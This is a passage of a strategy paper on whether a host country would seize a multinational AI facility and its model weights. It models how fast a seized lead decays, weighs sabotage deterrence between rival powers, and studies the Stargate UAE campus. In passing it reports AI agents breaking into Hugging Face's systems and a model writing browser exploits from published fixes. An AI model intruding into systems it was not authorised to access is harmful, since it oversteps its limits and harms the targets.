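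Bostrom also considers the danger of expropriation by the home government. He suggests public promises, data centres in several countries, treaties that protect foreign investors, and foreign holding companies that own part of the intellectual property. He would also keep some of the weights overseas, since a government has less reason to attempt a seizure if it knows it will miss important assets. Laws and promises give a government more to lose from a seizure, but it can still break them, so keeping weights overseas has the advantage of not depending on its good faith.

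He thinks AGI companies may be easier targets than arms manufacturers, which protect themselves by lobbying and by placing factories in important electoral districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs.

Belfield considers American nationalisation very unlikely. The government would have to either pay the market price, which he puts in the trillions, or expropriate the owners against strong legal and political opposition. Technology companies also make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, and no government wants to crash the stock market. These are good reasons not to seize American companies, but they protect foreign governments less, because American pension funds don't hold those governments' stakes and their citizens don't vote in American elections.

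The US government may not need to seize anything. It can already order companies to put its contracts first, restrict what they share with foreigners and place its own officials in their plants. The letter of June 2026 relied on existing export law. In Belfield's plan, the US government would also guard the data centres. The most likely form of defection is probably a series of restrictions on the partners' access, each with a security justification and each harder to respond to than a military takeover.

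### What the partners could threaten

A small host like Arden depends on its partners for chips, spare parts and later models, so they can impose the penalty *P* by stopping deliveries. They could also close their markets to its AI services or attack the facility.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is about sabotage between rival powers, not between members of a joint project. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a great power would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and would threaten to sabotage the rival's project by means ranging from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured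 AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want clear rules of escalation, openness about data centres, and data centres built far from cities.

Critics doubt that threatening sabotage would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states have to see how far a rival has got before they can act in time, and that chips, computing power and data centres are poor indicators of progress. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says such schemes assume that outsiders can both monitor progress and interrupt it early enough. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to turn the impulse into a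 stable form of deterrence.

Partners know about an open seizure the same day, but they may never detect secret copying, so a threat of sabotage could push a host to copy the model secretly instead of seizing the facility openly. A seizure is also difficult to interrupt in time because the model is already finished. Once Arden has moved a copy elsewhere, an attack on the facility can destroy only the chips.

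That would still be a heavy loss. If the partners destroyed the facility straight after a seizure, Arden would have only the copy on its own chips, worth 0.24*v* in the earlier example instead of 2.4*v*. If Arden believed this threat, the share that a patient host needs to stay in the project would fall from 7% to less than 1%.

A threat to attack the facility while the project is still running hastens the seizure it was meant to prevent, or at least encourages Arden to hide a copy somewhere safe. Suppose Arden thinks there is a 5% chance each quarter that a rival power or a nervous partner will wreck the facility during the project. If Arden expects a seized model to survive because it can spread copies around the country, the share it needs to stay in the project rises from 7% to about 19%. Partners who want to deter Arden would have to convince it that they will attack after a seizure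 and never before. That is hard if they have visibly prepared for an attack, or if a rival outside the project has made no such promise.

Threats of sabotage are least credible against the United States. MacAskill lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats other countries might use to stop Washington from building AGI alone. He admits that many of these demands and threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments might act differently if they expected to lose all their power. He also lists economic threats, such as refusing to supply chips and the lithography machines that make them, closing markets, or supplying China instead. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could hold out, because they depend on the United States for their defence against China. Refusing to sell lithography machines would slow new chip production over several years, but the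 chips the United States had already seized would keep running.

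## How fast a seized lead would shrink

The chips Arden seizes might run for years, but the model on them stops improving on the day of the seizure, while Arden's former partners and everyone else keep improving theirs. Premise 5 is that the gain still lasts long enough to matter. Whether that is true depends on what Arden wants from the model.

If Arden wants to be ahead of other states, its lead will probably be short-lived, because a model can fall from first place to fifth in a few months without any change to its files. If Arden wants help with ordinary work, the gain lasts much longer. A model that can translate contracts when it is seized can still do so five years later, though it lacks information about events after its training unless someone supplies the documents. If Arden wants to break into a neighbour's computer networks, the model is valuable until the neighbour improves its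 defences, which may happen well before or well after a rival trains a better model.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them, then finds the score that best explains each model's results. The scale is arbitrary, so a score is useful only for comparing models. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

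According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Progress with non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. These figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

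The seven-week figure makes a lead look more fragile than it is. The best score rises by 14 points a year, or about 2 points in seven weeks. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is 5 points wide, so a new leader is often only slightly better than the old one, or not measurably better. Arden would lose little by dropping to second place behind such a model.

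The lag of open-weight models is a better guide, because it shows how long Arden would have to wait to download a model as good as the one it seized. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or 7 index points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, for the first months of 2026. The months and points don't quite match, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The leading models may have improved unusually fast in early 2026, or a few large jumps may distort the average. Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than either figure.

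States differ more than these averages suggest. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. China has far more chips and engineers than most possible hosts. A small state that had to train its own model to match the seized one would probably take much longer than seven months, if it succeeded at all.

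METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people need for each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Globaia's chart of METR's data shows this "time horizon" doubling every 129 days since 2023 and reaching about 17 hours in April 2026.

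The newest horizon estimates are rough, and METR regards those above 16 hours as unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. Earlier estimates were also very uncertain. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. The horizon was only 27 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A host that needed reliable results would care more about the 27-minute figure, which was no better than that of older models.

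### A host that froze GPT-5 in August 2025

Suppose Arden had seized a facility in August 2025 that held GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and was close to the best model in the world.

Thirteen months later, in September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which put Arden's model 17 points behind. That gap is larger than the 13 points between o1-mini, from September 2024, and GPT-5 itself. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 174, and the gap had grown to 24 points. Epoch recalculates the index whenever it adds models, and earlier scores can shift by a few points, but not by enough to change the overall trend.

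METR's trend gives a similar result. If time horizons double every 129 days, they grow about eightfold in thirteen months. Arden's GPT-5 could still complete the tasks it completed in August 2025, but the models of Arden's former partners could complete tasks roughly eight times as long.

Arden would have lost its advantage over outsiders even sooner. Epoch AI compares the average open-weight gap of 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model was therefore probably about as capable as GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 led the index in the first half of 2026. Anyone with suitable chips could then have downloaded a model comparable to the one Arden had seized. Later that year, a good home computer might have been enough to run one, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight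 models*).

Arden's civil servants might not notice any of this, because GPT-5 would still answer their questions and write their software as well as it did on the first day. But Arden could have had the same service a few months later by buying chips and downloading an open model instead of seizing the facility. Taking the weights gave it a head start of perhaps half a year, after which the only gain left was the chips.

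### From lags to the decay factor

The comparison of staying with seizing in "When seizure pays better than staying in the project" depends on λ, the share of a frozen model's value that is left after each further quarter. If the model loses half its value every *h* months, then

$$\lambda = 0.5^{\,3/h}$$

because a quarter has three months. A half-life of four months gives 0.5 to the power of three-quarters, or about 0.6, and a half-life of twelve months gives about 0.84. The table adds other half-lives and the share of the project's value that a patient host (δ = 0.97) needs in order to stay.

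| Half-life | λ | Value left after a year | Share needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.35 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 months | 0.59 | 13% | 7% |
| 7 months | 0.74 | 30% | 11% |
| 12 months | 0.84 | 50% | 16% |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 71% | 27% |

Four months is close to METR's doubling time and to the lag of open-weight models, and seven months is the average lag of Chinese models. But a lag differs from a half-life, because a host that only values being ahead loses the whole gain, not half of it, when the next-best model catches up. If that takes four months, Arden would get the full value for one quarter and a third of it for the next, a total of about 1.3*v*, where *v* is what an up-to-date project is worth per quarter. With a half-life of four months, it would get 2.4*v*. The table therefore overstates what a host that wants a lead would gain from seizure.

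The table may understate the value a seized model keeps for a host that mainly wants the work done. Halving a model's METR time horizon doesn't halve its value, since many useful jobs take a person less than an hour. Government offices could keep using a two-year-old model for most of their work. The right λ for that work might be 0.9 or more if Arden couldn't get an equivalent model elsewhere, but open-weight models make that condition hard to meet in 2026.

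### How long an attack stays possible

The advantage from cyberattacks would shrink on a different schedule, because Arden can exploit a weakness in its neighbour's software until the neighbour repairs it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compares the hacking skills of open and closed models by testing them on specific tasks and on simulated networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

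Other evaluators found larger gaps. In October 2026, Epoch's separate index for cyber skills put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most skilled open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. So a host that seized the best cyber model in 2026 could expect roughly half a year before anyone else could download an equally capable one.

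Absolute AI capability keeps rising while the lead shrinks. AISI estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete without help was doubling about every eight months, and later results exceeded that trend.

Partners who kept a copy of the model could find and repair the weaknesses Arden wants to use, probably before outsiders caught up. But repairs take time. Open-source programmers usually publish corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare it with the old code to find the hole. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used published fixes that had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once.

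Such an attack doesn't require the world's best model. A frozen model could repeat it with every release, provided it can still understand the new code, and it would have weeks or months to attack organisations that install updates late. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open models who points out that criminals can change tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Defenders can use the same models, though. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

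The Firefox result also weakens the case for seizure, because the model involved was free. Arden would gain an extra advantage only from weaknesses that open models can't find, and only until its partners find them too. The one-time gain *S* is therefore larger for a host that has a target ready and strikes in the first weeks.

Biological weapons are the main exception. Vaccines and stocks of medicine improve far more slowly than software, so a model that could help design a pathogen would stay dangerous for years after newer models had overtaken it on every benchmark. AISI reported in December 2025 that models answer open-ended questions in chemistry and biology up to 60% better than its expert baseline. To build a weapon, a state would also need laboratories and skilled staff.

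### When the project has no competitors

All these rates come from open competition. Several companies train frontier models at once, researchers change employers and take ideas with them, and developers publish papers and weights. A developer that falls behind can also train its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

A project like MAGIC, which would have the sole right to train advanced AI, would remove most of the competition that shrinks a seized lead. Nobody would have a nearly finished rival model, and Arden couldn't download an equivalent after four months. The seized model would keep its rank and scarcity for longer.

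If the decay starts a year later than usual and then proceeds at λ = 0.6, seizure is worth about 5.9*v* to a patient host instead of 2.4*v*, and the share Arden needs in order to stay rises from 7% to 18%. With a two-year delay, the share rises to 27%, about the same as if the model had a half-life of two years from the start.

How long the partners would need to rebuild the model depends more on their chips than on their knowledge, because Dunmark's researchers trained it and could train it again. If Belmar and Corvia had enough chips at home for ordinary AI use, the partners could drop the ban and use those chips to repeat the training run within months. If all the big chip clusters were in Arden, the partners would first have to build new ones, with land, power lines and cooling. The host's lead therefore lasts longer if the ban also prevents members from keeping large clusters, or if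 the partners concentrate their chips in one place for efficiency.

A state outside the project that had obeyed the ban for five years would have no recent experience of large training runs and no access to the project's methods. The seven-month lag between China and the United States is therefore weak evidence of how long such a state would take to catch up.

### If the seized model can do AI research

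So far the seized model has been frozen because Arden lacks the people to build its successor, but the model might be able to do their work itself.

Banerjee considers speeding up AI research one of the few good reasons to steal a frontier model. He imagines that OpenAI has a GPT-8 that it uses only internally and that makes its AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold and might leapfrog its rivals.

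The multiplier applies to whatever research Arden already does. If Arden's researchers progress at a tenth of the speed of the frontier, a fivefold increase brings them to half the frontier's original speed. If the partners kept a copy, they also work five times as fast and the ratio stays at a tenth. Arden gains ground only if its partners have lost the model, or if the model supplies skills that Arden lacks and its partners already have.

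Whether such a model would keep improving itself is a separate question. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) analyze whether software improvements alone could keep accelerating once AI does the research. Better AI produces ideas faster, but each new idea is harder to find than the last, as in most industries. Their estimates from past data, like those of others, suggest that better algorithms don't by themselves make the next discoveries come faster. Acceleration would therefore depend on the extra help from more capable AI.

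In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how much AI must help with research for an acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. More efficient algorithms make the next AI model more capable, which makes research more productive, which improves the algorithms again. The acceleration sustains itself if this loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

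Their rough calibration has three steps.

1. Efficiency has tripled each year, meaning that the same capability needs a third of the training compute (the total amount of calculation that goes into training). Research effort also roughly tripled each year. So to keep up the pace, research effort has to triple whenever efficiency triples.
2. Each tripling of efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 7 points.
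3. Those 7 points therefore have to triple research productivity if no other input grows, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents launched. At that rate, seven points would almost double productivity, which is not enough to keep progress from slowing down again if the number of people and chips stopped growing. But they think the 9% has been rising lately. The inputs are also uncertain, with published estimates of how fast the whole process becomes more efficient ranging from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

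An acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half and stays there until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new architecture.

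In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments, did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories report

Most figures that AI companies publish about their own research measure activity more than progress. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as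 the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. Willison (2026) describes the line as staying near zero in February 2026, reaching about $150 in June and climbing to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the tools useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

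Anthropic also divided its work into 378 kinds of task and had its own models rate how much of each Claude does. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a general request and a person approved the result. No part was fully automated. The models' ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time.

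AI models doing research entirely on their own have done less well in outside tests. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder, the AI models made only small contributions. The task was hard for people too, who had needed around 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed at that stage.

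METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study so far. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

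The main evidence is the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 1.4 estimate may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was simply catching up with its rivals, but it may be too low if other companies' older models were better tuned to the benchmarks.

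METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. AI mostly helped by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

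Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster. Arden's staff in a joint project might see that information every day.

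METR also found that the newest models were not yet public. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. A host that seized a facility would get the models its partners were still testing, so its lead over the public would be some months longer than a comparison of released models suggests.

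A seized model that stays frozen loses its lead sooner when progress elsewhere is faster. At 15 points a year, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra would take nearly fourteen months to open, and at 29 points a year it would take seven. If the half-life of a seized model falls from four months to two, λ falls from 0.6 to about 0.35, and the share of the project's value that a patient host needs to stay in the project falls from 7% to 5%.

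The outcome would be different if the speed-up caused further speed-ups and the host owned the only system that could produce this effect. In November 2026, six forecasters at the AI Futures Project put METR's estimate into their own model. According to Globaia, all six now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. The forecasters call the analysis highly preliminary. Other commentators pointed out that a single jump in speed fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. With a single jump, progress would continue at about twice the old pace without accelerating further.

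### The same model with a tenth of the chips

Suppose the model can do useful AI research, Arden has seized it, and Corvia's backup still works. Both sides run the same model, which gives Arden the expertise it lacked, but the partners have ten times as many chips as Arden. How much does that difference matter?

Research needs people, chips for running AI researchers, and chips for experiments. The experiments take up more than outsiders might expect. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models, and 90% for experiments. Another is that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves two-thirds for everything else. If a company spends its money sensibly, these shares also show how strongly progress responds to each input. A simple version of research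 effort *R*, with *L* researchers and *X* chips, is then

$$R = L^{1/3}\,X^{2/3}$$

If Arden had as many researchers as its partners but a tenth of the chips, its effort would be about 22% of theirs (0.1 to the power of two-thirds). The table assumes that progress is proportional to effort and that the partners triple their efficiency every year, which gains them 7 points on Epoch's index.

| Arden's position | Research effort compared with the partners | Points gained in a year from better methods |
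|---|---|---|
| As many researchers as the partners | 22% | 1.5 |
| A third as many researchers | 15% | 1.1 |
| AI does all the research on both sides | 10% | 0.7 |

The last row, where AI replaces human researchers completely, is the most important. Arden's shortage of experts, which a host could never overcome by force, would no longer matter. But research would then depend entirely on chips, and Arden has a tenth of the chips, so its chip shortage would hold it back more.

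The formula favors Arden in one respect, because it assumes researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists have tried to measure how far this is possible in AI research, with inconclusive results. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips, extra people don't help and Arden stays at a tenth in all three rows.

The partners would also buy more chips, while Arden would get none from Belmar. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth would gain the partners about 9 points in a year, on top of the 7 from better methods. Arden would end the first year about 15 points behind, although both sides started with the same model. Its own research would narrow the gap by only about 1 point.

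Arden could not easily train a new model either. A training run with a tenth of the compute produces a model about 15 points weaker, if both use the same methods. Arden would need methods ten times as efficient, or a run ten times as long, just to match the model it had seized. A tenfold gain in efficiency takes about two years at the frontier's usual pace, and Arden would progress much more slowly. It would do better to keep adapting the seized model, since that takes far less compute than training a new one.

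This result changes if Arden has the only copy, because its partners would have to work without the model's help. In the most favourable row of the table, Arden progresses at 22% of its partners' rate. Banerjee's fivefold multiplier would raise that to about 110%, slightly faster than partners with ten times as many chips and no AI assistance. That is an upper limit, because the multiplier assumes enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers, and because the partners would still have open-weight models that help them almost as much as the seized model would. With the twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, Arden would reach only 43%.

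Arden's position is much stronger if it captures most of the project's chips along with the only copy of the model, as it might in a single-site project like MAGIC. In that case, if each point on the index did raise research productivity by more than 15%, Arden's lead would grow every month until the partners had rebuilt. But its researchers, or its AI, would still have to run very large experiments on chips that nobody will repair.

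## The Gulf AI campuses as a test of the argument

No state has yet hosted a joint AI facility under a treaty, so none has been able to seize one. The nearest real case is a campus that American companies are building with an Emirati company near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). As in Arden, the host provides the land and electricity, and its partners provide the chips and the models.

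### Who builds, runs and supplies Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the project in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would start with a 1-gigawatt data centre and grow to 5 gigawatts, and the Emirati AI company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, at $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the Emirati president's brother, controls G42. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The companies announced that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's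 data centres in the United States.

The first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* called this phase almost finished. The rest will take much longer. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

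It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the weights of its best models in Abu Dhabi. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. That sounds like inference. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference benefits from being close to users, while training can happen almost anywhere. To serve a model from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to load its weights onto chips there, but it could also serve an older model locally and answer the hardest requests from the United States. Even if the whole capability is in the files, as the argument's first premise holds, the host benefits only if OpenAI decides to send them.

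### Licence-free chips until April 2027

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE off its lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and into a group with close American allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). BIS still requires a licence for advanced AI chips, but with large exceptions.

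| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips | Expiry of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Not required | None |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | Not required | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not required | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Required, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
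| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Required | – |

If G42 and Core42 are not American companies by the deadline, they must apply to BIS to keep their status. Export-control experts told the business news service EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how to meet it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks American ownership would ruin G42's offer of "sovereign AI", since its customers want computing power that American law cannot reach. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely try to keep the status than restructure the company.

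Leber had earlier criticised the rule with two colleagues in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), which found it unclear what the United States had got in return for relaxing its controls so much. The United States did get a deadline, which slows the obsolescing bargain. Nvidia cannot take its chips back from Abu Dhabi, but the campus needs many more of them and Washington can stop the next delivery, which gives the host a reason to keep the deal.

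The deadline could also weaken that reason. If Abu Dhabi came to believe it would lose its access in April anyway, it would gain less by behaving well until then. Saudi Arabia is in an even weaker position, because its state-owned AI company, Humain, buys chips under a licence that Washington can revoke.

### The American measures of November 2026

A second BIS rule took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it should stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A summary by the law firm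 Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" in units of processing performance. It is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a 200-megawatt site could hold.

This control applies worldwide, so it covers data centres in the UAE. The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not for the approved Emirati buyers. It also formally abolishes the export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. This may have little practical effect, because the department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that earlier rule. Still, American export law now has detailed rules about who in Abu Dhabi may receive a chip, but no separate category for model weights, which are the main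 concern of the argument about seizure.

A day later President Trump threatened American companies that build data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He mentioned a planned site in Finland, admitted he had not yet told his own officials, and did not say when the tax would start or whom it would affect. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* suggested that the threat might speed up home-grown AI in the Gulf. Earlier that month the UAE had joined eight other American partners in promising to safeguard sensitive AI technology, so it was still trying to look like a safe host.

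Each surprise of this kind makes Abu Dhabi think the project is less likely to survive on the agreed terms, which lowers the value of staying.

### What analysts fear

Brookings published the first paper of a series on overseas AI data centres in August 2026. It covers four kinds of risk, and open seizure is not among them:

- Foreign intelligence services, insiders or others could steal weights, sabotage the site or gain covert access to it.
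- The host's laws could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
- If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, their hosts could use this in a diplomatic dispute, because moving the sites would be slow and expensive.
- An enemy could attack the buildings.

The third risk is an obsolescing bargain, in which the host demands better terms once the foreign company has invested, without taking over the facility. A host that can raise the price of staying, or merely hint at trouble with the electricity supply, may get most of what it wants and keep its foreign engineers. The second risk is similar because a government with a legal right to demand access does not need to send soldiers.

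Analysts worry about theft because of who would be guarding the weights. RAND's warning about hosts' intelligence services is relevant here because the national security adviser also controls the company building the site. That is not evidence that he intends to steal anything, but it ties the contractor closely to the state. Jesse Marks, who runs an advisory firm, pointed out to EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it.

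### What a takeover would yield

Suppose the UAE seized the first 200 megawatts on the day they opened, with a current OpenAI model loaded on Blackwell chips. By the estimates in "What a host would control the day after taking an AI facility", the site could run about 100,000 copies of the model, or 10,000 if Emirati engineers reached only a tenth of the benchmark speed. Emirati engineers would start with more experience than Arden's because Core42 already sells cloud computing.

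The income would be modest for such a rich state. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. Two such sites would bring in just under $5 billion a year, if customers were willing to buy from a government that had just seized them.

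The Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, more than 200 times that sum. Washington could freeze much of it, as the United States and its allies froze some $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so taking OpenAI's model would hurt a company that the UAE partly owns. And the campus is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops while the UAE is under attack from Iran. The penalty *P* in the earlier formulas is therefore probably much larger for Abu Dhabi than for a host with no investments in the United States and no American troops on its soil.

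A year later the takeover would look worse. At the rates in "How fast a seized lead would shrink", the model would have lost most of its value, and an open-weight model would probably be as good. The chips would still work, but Abu Dhabi would never get the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE. If it wanted to seize the cluster, it would do better to wait until its partners had finished building the cluster.

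Abu Dhabi made a similar choice in 1974. It took 60% of its main oil concessions and left the rest to foreign companies, while most of its neighbours were taking full ownership.

Secret copying looks more attractive than seizure in this case, and the July rule strengthens its appeal. In the earlier comparison, a copy was worth only a tenth as much as the seized facility because Arden had few chips of its own. But G42, Core42 and the Emirati armed forces can now buy advanced chips without a licence. If their combined chips matched the facility's, a copy would be worth as much as the seized model, and the UAE would keep its place in the project unless someone noticed. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, but he looks for diverted goods, and no goods go missing when someone copies a file.

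Unsurprisingly, then, the governments and companies involved worry more about other things. American rules are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power from China, G42 has to secure its supply after April, and Emirati officials have had to deal with missiles.

### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes cut the power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Six months later AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. In April 2026 the Iranian armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of its supposed location.

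Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four said the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, interceptors against drones and missiles, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

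Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect returns on projects. Before the war, the UAE ranked first of the ten countries in their model, mainly because projects there took only about 22 months. A six-month delay with somewhat higher building and insurance costs would put the UAE's returns 1.7% below those in the United States. In a longer war, the UAE would fall to sixth place, 7.8% behind. They call these figures highly uncertain, but foreign partners may have reasons to leave the Gulf long before the host would want to expel them.

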